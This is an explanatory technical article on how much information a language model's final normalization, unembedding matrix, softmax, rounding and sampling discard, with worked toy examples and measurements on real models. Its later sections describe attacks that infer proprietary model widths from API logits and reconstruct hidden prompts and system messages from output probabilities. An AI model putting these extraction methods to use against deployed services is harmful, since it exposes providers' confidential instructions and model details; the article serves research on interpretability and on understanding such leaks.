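# Does the unembedding matrix discard information from a language model's final hidden state?

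## From the final hidden state to the next word, and what each step can lose

A language model continues a text one token at a time. Tokens may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or white space, and they come from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Most current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the transformer keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The final hidden state is the vector at the latest position after the last layer. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a large table of numbers, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends that token to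 the text and repeats the process.

The final hidden state affects the text only through the scores produced by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Researchers who inspect models want to know how accurately the output reflects what the model has computed. Companies that sell access to a model and keep its instructions secret want to know how much the output reveals.

People use "discard" here in three senses. In an exact loss, two different final hidden states produce exactly the same output, so no one can tell from the output alone which state produced it, however precise the numbers are. In a practical loss, the information is recoverable in principle but not in practice, because the computer rounded the scores, the provider hides them, or only the chosen token is available instead of the full list of scores. Unexpressed information is present in the hidden state, and often in the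 scores too, but doesn't appear in the answer. For example, a model that gives "cup" a probability of 51% and "glass" 49% may print "cup", and a reader who sees only that word can't tell that the two were nearly tied.

### From state to token

Call the final hidden state r, and its width, the number of entries in it, d. Before the unembedding reads r, a final normalization rescales it. In the Llama and Qwen families of models this step is RMSNorm (root mean square normalization), which computes

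uⱼ = γⱼ rⱼ / √((r₁² + … + r_d²)/d + ε)

for each entry j. Apart from ε, the square root is the typical size of an entry of r. The weights γⱼ come from training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts from every entry the mean of all d entries and adds a learned constant at the end. Either way the result, u, is the normalized final hidden state.

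The unembedding matrix W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and each row has d entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, that makes 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, by the figures that Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives. The product z = Wu is a list of V scores, the logits. Each logit is the dot product of one token's row with u: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities,

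pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)),

which are all positive and sum to one. A decoder either draws a token at random with these probabilities or always takes the most probable one, a rule known as greedy decoding.

Training does not require sampling tokens, because the training text already contains the next one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. At a given position, this loss depends on the final hidden state only through the probabilities, so training does not directly favor keeping information in r that the later steps remove.

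### When a matrix loses nothing

The unembedding puts out far more numbers than it takes in. The Llama matrix turns a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 128,256 numbers.

Whether W discards information depends on its null space, the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. If x is in the null space, then W(u + x) = Wu + Wx = Wu, so adding x to the state u doesn't change any logit. The rank of W is the number of independent directions of the state that do change the logits. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to d.

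Now Wx is also a weighted sum of the columns of W: x₁ times the first column, plus x₂ times the second, and so on. Suppose the columns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then the only way to make such a sum vanish is to set every weight to zero. The null space contains nothing but the zero vector, the rank is d, and two different normalized states can never share the same logits. There is even a formula for going back, u = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz. With fewer tokens than dimensions this could not work. With some thirty times more tokens than dimensions it can, provided the d columns are independent, and whether trained matrices meet that condition is something to measure. (What a rank of d does restrict is the range of distributions a model can produce, since the logits fill only a d-dimensional slice of a V-dimensional space.)

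Rank alone is too coarse a measure on real computers, since it counts a direction that barely affects the scores the same as one that dominates them. Singular values measure the strength of each direction's effect. Any matrix can be decomposed into perpendicular singular directions v₁, …, v_d, each with a singular value σᵢ, the factor by which the matrix scales that direction. If u moves by one unit along vᵢ, the logits move by a distance σᵢ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all V logits. In symbols, W = Σ σᵢ aᵢ vᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is the pattern in which the movement spreads over the vocabulary. Directions with σᵢ = 0 span the null space. Those with the smallest nonzero singular values are the weakly read directions, which the unembedding passes on with only a small effect on the logits.

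### What normalization and softmax remove

Normalization comes before these steps and also loses information. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so two final hidden states that differ only in length, such as r and 3r, come out the same. Zhang and Sennrich introduced the method in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) and regarded this kind of invariance as a source of robustness. The learned weights γ cannot restore the length. The rescaled vectors all lie on a sphere, and the weights stretch it into an ellipsoid that is the same for every input, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves for both kinds of normalization. If a weight is exactly zero, the corresponding entry of the state is lost too.

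Because of the constant ε, normalization does not completely remove the length of r. A longer r ends up slightly closer to the ellipsoid than a shorter one, so with unlimited precision one could recover the length from that distance. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, a state whose typical entry has size 1 comes out, before the weights are applied, with typical size 0.999995, and a state twice as long comes out with 0.99999875. The gap is about four parts in a million. Just below 1, the 16-bit number format that many models use has a spacing a thousand times larger than that gap, so the length is lost in practice.

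LayerNorm permanently loses the hidden vector's mean by subtracting it. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe LayerNorm as three steps: remove the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is the same as subtracting the mean, scale what remains to length one, then multiply by √d. The learned weights and constants applied afterwards are the same for every input, so they cannot restore a mean that differed between inputs. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that, on average, the hidden vectors had almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), even in the two models with RMSNorm, which does not remove it. This suggests that LayerNorm mostly deletes something close to zero, though a particular vector could still have a larger component in that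 direction.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount c to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(c), so the probabilities don't change. The differences between logits can still be recovered, since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. The softmax therefore loses further information about the hidden state only if moving the hidden state in some direction raises all V logits equally. When the columns of W are independent, there is at most one such direction, and often there will be none, because tens of thousands of token rows would all need the same nonzero dot product with it.

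In total, the only exact losses for a LayerNorm model with independent columns in W are the hidden state's mean, its length (almost entirely), and at most one further direction, out of several thousand dimensions.

### Two numbers and three tokens

All of these cases can be shown in a model small enough to work out by hand. Its normalized final hidden state has two entries, its vocabulary has three tokens, and its unembedding matrix has rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). For the state (2,1), the logits are 2, 1 and 3, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

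Someone who has only these probabilities and the matrix can recover the state (2,1). The third logit minus the first equals the state's second entry, and log(p₃/p₁) = 1, so that entry is 1. The first logit minus the second equals the first entry minus the second, and log(p₁/p₂) = 1, so the first entry is 2. The softmax removes the overall level of the logits, but this loses no information about the state here, because no change to the state raises all three logits equally.

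The argument also works for full-size models. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove that ratios of this kind, taken against one reference token, are a linear function of the vector that the unembedding reads. Given the matrix and d suitable ratios, one can solve d linear equations for the vector's d entries.

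If the rows are instead (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), the second column is all zeros, and the logits for (2,1) are 2, 4 and 6, the same as for (2,5) or (2,−40). The rank has dropped to one, and the null space consists of all multiples of (0,1). The log ratio log(p₂/p₁) = 2 still gives the first entry, but the second cannot be recovered, however precise the arithmetic.

With the rows (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), the same entry is lost, but at a later step. This matrix has rank two, so the logits 3, 5 and 7 determine the state. The softmax then removes the second entry, because that entry adds the same amount to every logit.

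Last, take the matrix with rows (1,0), (0,0.01) and (1,0.01). Its columns are independent, so like the first matrix it loses nothing in exact arithmetic. The logits for (2,1) are 2, 0.01 and 2.01. The second entry is again recovered from log(p₃/p₁), which is now 0.01 and has to be multiplied by 100. This multiplies any error by 100 too. If the measured log ratio is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the second entry comes out as 2 instead of 1, so an error of 0.01 in the log ratio becomes an error of 1 in the state. The singular values are about 1.41 and 0.012 for this matrix, compared with about 1.73 and 1 for the first.

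Nazir and colleagues first tried to recover a state of width d using the first d tokens of the vocabulary, then using a random set of d + 100 tokens, which worked better. They suspect that some of the early tokens have nearly dependent rows, which would make the equations degenerate.

### Rounding, and the one token that remains

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that, as Wu and Xu note in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. This gives 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two tokens whose logits are one step apart in that range differ in probability by a factor of exp(0.125), or about 13%, and the format cannot record a smaller difference.

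In the last toy matrix, the state (20,1) has logits of 20, 0.01 and 20.01. In bfloat16, the first and third both round to 20. The second entry of the state can then be recovered only from the logit of token 2, which bfloat16 stores with a smaller absolute rounding error because it is small.

Exact ties of this kind occur in working models. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school mathematics problems, once in bfloat16 and once in another 16-bit format with finer steps, always choosing the top token. The two runs produced different text on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two bfloat16 logits were exactly equal at the token where the texts first differed.

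Du and colleagues tried to repair this by sorting the finished logits into coarse bins, so that tiny differences between the formats would no longer count, but it changed nothing. They also recomputed the logits from the hidden state in 32-bit arithmetic, only at steps where the top two were within 0.001 of each other, and this raised the number of problems with identical text from 41 to 63. In those cases, then, the final hidden state still held the distinction and the rounded multiplication lost it, which is a clear example of practical loss. That loss does not explain every case. In 29 of the 59, the gap at the unembedding was larger than 0.001, which Du and colleagues attribute to rounding errors that had built up in earlier layers.

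Rounding can also make the probabilities change when all logits shift by the same amount. In exact arithmetic the softmax ignores such a shift, but in floating point a large shift can move the logits into a range where representable numbers are further apart. For example, subtracting 1,025 from logits of 0 and 1 gives −1,025 and −1,024, and the true probabilities stay at 27% and 73%. But bfloat16 numbers with magnitudes between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart, so −1,025 rounds to −1,024 and the two probabilities become equal. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that in long training runs the logits grew, rounding error at the unembedding rose by orders of magnitude, and the loss soon diverged permanently. Runs that computed the unembedding in 32 bits stayed stable.

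Logits can also vary between runs in the same numerical format. Wu and Xu ran 500 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. Batching changes the order in which numbers are added, and the largest change in any logit averaged 0.28. The top token changed on only 1% of prompts, mostly those where two candidates had nearly equal logits. This noise therefore hardly matters for choosing a word, but it can cause large errors when reconstructing a weakly read direction. The last toy matrix requires dividing by 0.01, which turns a logit error of 0.28 into an error of 28 in the reconstructed state.

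The discussion so far assumes access to the logits, but a reader sees only one token. According to *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one entry among that many. A final hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits of memory. Both figures can overstate the information involved, because much of the state's storage may hold nothing of interest and a token that the model was nearly certain to produce carries almost no information. Even so, no other step in the chain loses nearly as much.

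The loss in sampling is practical, because anyone who can run the same prompt repeatedly can estimate the probabilities from how often each token appears. The number of draws needed depends on the singular values. Estimating the second entry of the state (2,1) with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 560 draws with the first toy matrix and about 4.3 million with the last.

### What else reads the last layer

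The output of a transformer's last layer enters no further layer, which determines how much any of these losses can matter. In each layer, attention lets the computation at one token draw on the vectors that enter that layer at earlier tokens, as *Think before you speak* (2023) sets out. So layer 5 at the current position can use what layer 4 produced at every earlier position. In a standard model, only the unembedding uses the last layer's output, and during generation it uses only the output at the latest position. *InAttention* (2024) points out that the final vectors at all earlier positions are of no use by then, because they serve to predict tokens that the text already contains.

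The final hidden state therefore influences the rest of the text only through the chosen token. Any content that the unembedding fails to pass on, or that the draw of one token leaves out, cannot affect later text through that vector. The same content may well persist in the earlier layers, where later positions can still access it.

There is evidence that models remove some information from the residual stream in their last layers, before the unembedding matrix W is applied. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, to identify the previous token from the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. The probe's loss was 2.16 at layer 10, which corresponds to a typical probability of 12% on the right token, and 3.98 at layer 12, which corresponds to 2%. Over the same layers, the vector became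 a better predictor of the next token. Most of what a simple classifier could read about the previous token was therefore gone before the unembedding, so no choice of W could have preserved it.

Kim also built a model that breaks the standard rule by using one stack of layers to store context and a second to predict, with every predicting layer reading the storing stack's final output. In this model, the previous token remained recoverable through the top of the storing stack. An ordinary transformer uses a single vector for both storage and prediction, but no later position reads the last layer's output, so that output is used only for prediction.

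## How many directions real unembedding matrices ignore

In nearly every model that researchers have measured, the columns of the unembedding matrix are linearly independent, so the matrix discards no direction of the normalized final hidden state. In most models, even the weakest directions affect the logits fairly strongly. The known exceptions with large vocabularies are about a dozen directions in one small model and two or three in two others. If a model's vocabulary is smaller than its width, the matrix has to ignore most directions.

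GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed the singular values of its unembedding matrix and found that they drop sharply to near zero around index 755. Roughly a dozen directions, under 2% of the width, therefore barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space because their singular values are not exactly zero. They also found last-layer neurons whose output lies almost entirely in this space.

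Most other spectra decline smoothly. Xu measured seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, and examined the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values (205 of 4,096 in Llama). In every model, the largest singular value in this group was within 0.3% of the next larger one, so no gap separates these directions from the rest. Their mean squared singular value was 0.31 to 0.41 of the average over all directions. The square roots of these ratios are 0.56 to 0.64, so a step along a typical direction in this group moves the logits 56% to 64% as far as an equal step along a typical direction overall. By contrast, in the toy matrix whose second entry had to be multiplied by 100, the smaller singular value was less than 1% of the larger.

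Two directions in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B do fall far below the curve, with singular values less than a twentieth of the median for the lowest 5%. The final normalization causes this by multiplying a few entries of the state by learned weights close to zero, so almost nothing of those entries reaches W.

These entries vary a lot from one text to the next, unlike the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, which is usually near zero. Xu compared each text's state, before the weights apply, with the average state. Within the lowest 5% of directions, the two near-zero ones in Qwen3-8B accounted for 43% of the squared difference, and the three in Qwen3-1.7B accounted for 38%.

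### Why the choice of matrix changes the spectrum

The near-zero directions in Qwen appear only if the analyst counts the normalization weights as part of the unembedding. Let n be the state after the normalization has rescaled it but before it applies the weights γ. The logits are W diag(γ) n, where diag(γ) multiplies each entry of n by its weight. Folding the weights into W means multiplying column j of W by γⱼ, which gives a single matrix that applies directly to n. The logits stay the same, but the singular values can change. For example, folding the weights (1, 0.01) into the first toy matrix, with rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), gives the last toy matrix, with rows (1,0), (0,0.01) and (1,0.01), and changes the singular values from 1.73 and 1 to 1.41 and 0.012. Anyone who examined W alone would conclude that both entries of n strongly affect the logits, and would miss that the normalization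 weights shrink the second entry a hundredfold.

A second adjustment, centring, subtracts from each column of W its average over the vocabulary. This removes any shift common to all logits, which doesn't affect the softmax output. The toy matrix with rows (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1) has singular values of about 4.08 and 0.60. Neither is zero, even though one direction has no effect on the probabilities. After centring, the rows are (−1,0), (0,0) and (1,0), and the singular values are about 1.41 and 0. Centring can lower the rank by at most one, because it subtracts the same row from every token's row.

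Centring can also affect the largest singular values. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) folds the weights into the unembedding of LLaMA-2 13B and finds one large singular value, with the rest declining only at the very end. The 7B and 70B versions look similar. A token's component along the top direction largely reflects how frequent the token is. Centring would shrink the top singular value to the extent that all tokens share that component, but would keep the differences between frequent and rare tokens.

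Models with LayerNorm need a third adjustment, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the state before W is applied. Xu removes the mean direction, which reduces Pythia-1B's matrix from 50,304 × 2,048 to 50,304 × 2,047. Removing the direction but keeping all the columns makes one singular value exactly zero by construction. Stolfo and colleagues also centre weights applied to a LayerNorm's output, so one of GPT-2's dozen directions may be the mean direction.

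### Training choices behind the spectrum

GPT-2's sharp drop may come partly from dropout, which sets random entries of the state to zero during training and so rewards a model for storing information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest.

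Other settings matter as well. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and measured the effective rank of each unembedding matrix. This quantity is

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_d).

The effective rank equals d when all singular values are the same and approaches 1 when one is much larger than the rest. The first toy matrix has an effective rank of 1.93 and the last one 1.05, although both have rank 2. Larger training batches consistently raised the effective rank. Weaker weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, lowered it substantially.

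Effective rank was a poor guide to how well a model predicts. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80% of the maximum. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a model closely matched to Pythia-14M, using a small batch size and fewer tokens, and its effective rank fell low without its loss rising. Earlier researchers had attributed the decline of small Pythia models late in training to low effective rank, and the two do coincide in Pythia-14M.

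Low effective rank seemed to hurt performance once numerical precision dropped. Some of the smallest models, which had trained with weak weight decay, predicted well despite an extremely low effective rank, but deteriorated badly when Kulkarni and colleagues compressed their weights to fewer bits. This would happen if the unembedding passed information through directions with very small singular values and rounding errors then erased it in practice. But compression can also damage other parts of the model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the unembedding.

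### Counting directions from the outside

Anyone who can collect a model's logits can check these measurements without access to its weights. The logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, so no more than d of them can be linearly independent, however many the model produces. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that a similar limit holds for the probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses the limit on logits to infer the widths of models from their outputs.

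Rounding complicates the count because it turns singular values that should be zero into tiny positive ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore sort the singular values of the collected logits from largest to smallest, find the largest relative drop between neighbours, and treat every value after it as zero. They tested the method on six open models whose widths are public.

| Model | True width | Width inferred from logits |
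|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Finlayson and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the true width each time.

A match between the two widths is strong evidence that W has full rank. The rank of the collected logits cannot exceed the rank of W or the number of independent directions among the states that produced them. If the logits reach rank d, then W ignores no direction completely and the states span all d directions. A lower rank could be due to either the matrix or the states.

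Results for closed models are less certain. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and any faulty outputs in the collection would add directions.

GPT-2 small is the only model in the table with a clear shortfall. Its 11 missing directions agree well with the dozen or so near-zero singular values that Stolfo and colleagues found by decomposing the weights. To explain the shortfall, Carlini and colleagues decomposed the final hidden activations from 10,000 prompts and found only 757 directions at default precision. When they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions were in use, though the last dozen or so were far weaker than the rest, so the loss is practical rather than exact.

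The similar counts don't prove that these are the same directions. In the models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the effective rank of the unembedding correlated little with that of the final-layer states, so we can't simply infer one from the other. Very small normalization weights, like those in Qwen, could explain both findings, because they would shrink some entries of the state before W multiplies them and would also shrink the matching columns of the folded matrix. One could check directly whether GPT-2's weights are small enough in the right places.

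The direction that LayerNorm removes can also be detected from the logits. LayerNorm ends by adding the same constants to every state, which can raise the rank of the logits from d − 1 back to d. Carlini and colleagues canceled the effect of these constants by subtracting the average logit vector. The last singular value then fell for the GPT-2 and Pythia models but not for LLaMA, whose normalization does not subtract the mean. They saw the same fall in two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose weights are not public.

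### When the vocabulary is smaller than the state

All the matrices so far have many more rows than columns. Some models have a much smaller vocabulary because their tokens are single bytes, amino acids or DNA letters. If V is smaller than d, the rank of W is at most V, and its null space has at least d − V dimensions.

The softmax adds one more. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and V logits have V − 1 independent differences, for instance each of the others minus the first. Each of these differences is the dot product of the state with a fixed vector, the difference between two rows of W. A change to the state leaves the prediction untouched if it is perpendicular to all V − 1 of those vectors. In a space of d dimensions, at least

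d − (V − 1) = d − V + 1

independent directions meet that condition. With 256 tokens and a width of 4,096, the prediction ignores at least 3,841 directions, or 94% of them. This loss is exact.

Published models come close to this example. ByT5 (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) reads and writes text as raw bytes, with a vocabulary of 256 byte values and three special tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, an already trained model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, into a byte model with 384 tokens.

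| Model | V | d | Directions ignored, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 Small | 259 | 1,472 | 1,214 (82%) |
| ByT5 XXL | 259 | 4,672 | 4,414 (94%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, byte version | 384 | 5,120 | 4,737 (93%) |

Genome models can effectively ignore even more directions. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* reports that Evo 2 7B has internal vectors of 4,096 numbers and a tokenizer that gives each DNA letter its own byte token. If the unembedding matrix has one row per byte value, it would again ignore at least 3,841 directions. If the model also gives negligible probability to every byte except the four DNA letters, its prediction depends almost entirely on three log ratios, and about 4,093 directions hardly affect it.

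In models like these, the rank of the logits can't exceed V, so it no longer reveals the width.

The Qwen conversion is the closest thing to an experiment on how ignoring so many directions affects a model. Zhang and colleagues deleted all but 384 rows of the unembedding matrix, deleted the same rows from the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, and left the layers between them unchanged. Then they trained the whole model further, for 179 hours on eight GPUs. The converted model showed no detectable difference from the original on tests of competition mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. It lost four to six points on some other tests, including a set of Chinese exam questions, and did better at tasks that involve spelling.

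The byte model takes about four steps to write what the original wrote in one, but four steps with at most 383 independent logit differences each still give only about 1,500 numbers, against up to 5,120 for a single step of the original. Because of the additional training, we can't tell what the cut alone would have done. Still, a model can evidently keep most of its abilities when its unembedding ignores over 90% of the final hidden state's dimensions. This is consistent with later positions drawing on the earlier layers, which the size of the unembedding doesn't restrict.

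In this model family, another layer can also use the directions that the unembedding ignores. Qwen models come with a small extra layer that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, and it takes the hidden state directly as input, along with the embedding of the next token. For the byte version, Zhang and colleagues trained this layer to draft 15 bytes ahead, the length of five Chinese characters, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The layer receives all 5,120 numbers in the hidden state, including any information the unembedding discards.

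## Recovering the hidden state and the prompt from output probabilities

If a model's unembedding matrix has full rank, the model's output probabilities should be enough to reconstruct the normalized final hidden state. Researchers have reconstructed hidden states this way, and some have then recovered hidden prompts word for word.

A language model maps a prompt, which is a finite sequence of tokens, to a final hidden state, and then maps that state to a list of probabilities. Either map could lose information even if the other doesn't, so evidence about whether one loses information doesn't show whether the other does.

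### Solving for the state

The second map is the easier one to reverse, because log ratios of probabilities equal differences between logits. Let wᵢ be the row of W for token i. With the last token, V, as the reference,

log(pᵢ/p_V) = zᵢ − z_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · u.

Each log ratio is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of u, and the weights are the same for every prompt. Let a be the vector of log ratios for d tokens, and let A be the d × d matrix whose rows are the differences wᵢ − w_V. Then a = Au, which Nazir and colleagues prove as a theorem. If A has full rank, u = A⁻¹a. The earlier recovery of (2,1) from three token probabilities is an example of this calculation with d = 2.

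A has full rank only if the chosen tokens have sufficiently different rows in the unembedding matrix and no direction of the state raises all logits equally. Someone without the weights can't compute A⁻¹, but a still contains all the information in u, expressed in different coordinates. A model trained on many examples of a can learn to use it directly, without converting it back to u.

The theorem recovers the normalized state u, which Nazir and colleagues call h, but not whatever the final normalization removed from the raw state.

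### From probabilities to prompts

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to try to recover a prompt from next-token probabilities. They ran 2.33 million instructions through Llama 2 7B and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary at the position right after the prompt. Then they trained T5-base, a 222-million-parameter model, to generate the prompt from those probabilities. On held-out instructions, this inverter reproduced 27% of prompts exactly. The figure was 23% for the chat version of Llama 2.

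Many of the incorrect reconstructions were close to the original prompt. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* was published, and the inverter returned a question about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in its year of publication.

Nazir and colleagues trained the same kind of inverter on log ratios for d + 100 random tokens, about 4,200 in Llama 2 7B. It also recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Leaving out 87% of the probabilities did not measurably reduce exact recovery, as expected from the theorem.

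The shorter input made it practical to use several steps of the model's answer instead of one. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The inverters were trained only on the instructions, so the other two columns show how they perform on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

| Method and input | Held-out instructions | Programming prompts | Helpfulness and safety prompts |
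|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 1 step (tuned for this model) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Earlier method using generated text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 steps (trained on 32) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The 51% and 60% are strong results for an attack, but they overstate what a single hidden state reveals, because models tend to restate the prompt as they answer it. The inverter could recover some prompt words only after a related word had appeared in the answer. In one example, it found "afraid" after the answer had mentioned "fear". The one-step row better indicates what a single state reveals, and its drop from 24% to 3% on programming prompts suggests that the inverter relies heavily on having learned what prompts in its training collection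 look like.

These figures are also only lower bounds on the information in the probabilities, since a better inverter might recover more. Nazir and colleagues had less success with Llama 3 Instruct (33% of held-out instructions) and much less with system messages, the hidden instructions that companies most want to protect. On two sets of system messages, the inverter's guesses scored 34% and 38% for token overlap.

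### Do different prompts always give different states?

An inverter may fail because the information is missing or because the inverter is too weak. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that the information is never missing from the final hidden state. They prove that the map from prompts to these states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different states.

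For two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a function of the model's parameters. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some parameter settings give the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can be set so that the final state copies that token's embedding. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy a differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same final state. Because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, the probability that any two of them share a final state is also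 zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent is a smooth map that can't shrink a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of training steps.

The proof assumes random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, smooth activation functions such as GELU, step sizes between 0 and 1, and real-valued parameters with unlimited precision. Someone could still deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) gives a similar proof and lists some common training practices that the proof doesn't cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

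Two prompts can easily lead to the same answer, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a function from text to vectors. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, explains that the result seems counterintuitive to anyone who thinks of a model as a function from text to text.

### Separate prompts in a lossy matrix

Keeping every prompt distinct is a far weaker requirement than preserving every direction of the state. The toy matrix with rows (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) discards the state's second entry. But if a model accepts only three prompts, and these lead to the states (0.3, 5), (0.7, 1) and (1.1, −2), the first entry is enough to tell them apart.

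Real models also accept an enormous but finite number of prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small modification extends the injectivity proof from hidden states to output probabilities. The extension is natural because the normalization, unembedding and softmax are smooth in the same sense as the earlier layers. In exact arithmetic, even a byte-level model whose unembedding discards 94% of the state's dimensions would therefore almost surely produce different output probabilities for each prompt.

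Someone who worked out the prompt from the output probabilities, and had the model's weights, could run the model on that prompt and get the entire raw hidden state, including the length and mean that normalization removes. The normalization and unembedding do merge vectors that differ only in the ignored directions, but in exact arithmetic, two actual prompts would almost never produce two vectors that merge this way.

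### Rebuilding the prompt from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers prompts exactly from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. Given the model's weights and the states at some layer, it tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state. It then fixes that token and tries candidates for the second, and so on. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

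SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds on average. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and ten of them were random strings. Trying tokens in random order also succeeded but took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published code on 100 other prompts of ten tokens each and again recovered all of them.

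SIPIT needs the states at every position, though. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes it as reconstructing a prompt from its last state, but Nikolaou and colleagues say that an efficient algorithm for that case remains future work. With only the last state, the first token can't be checked on its own, so the obvious exhaustive search has to consider whole prompts, or about 10⁴⁵ candidates for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. We can therefore learn little from SIPIT's perfect score about how much anyone can extract from the single vector that the unembedding receives at one step.

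The two lines of work can be combined if a provider reveals the full probabilities at every position of a hidden prompt. The log ratios would then give the normalized state at each position, and a search like SIPIT's could test candidate tokens against those states one at a time. Normally, though, a user sees probabilities only for the answer.

### What rounding does to the argument

With finite precision, some different prompts must produce the same final hidden state once prompts are long enough. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Each token in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and the count doesn't show that any two sensible texts share a state.

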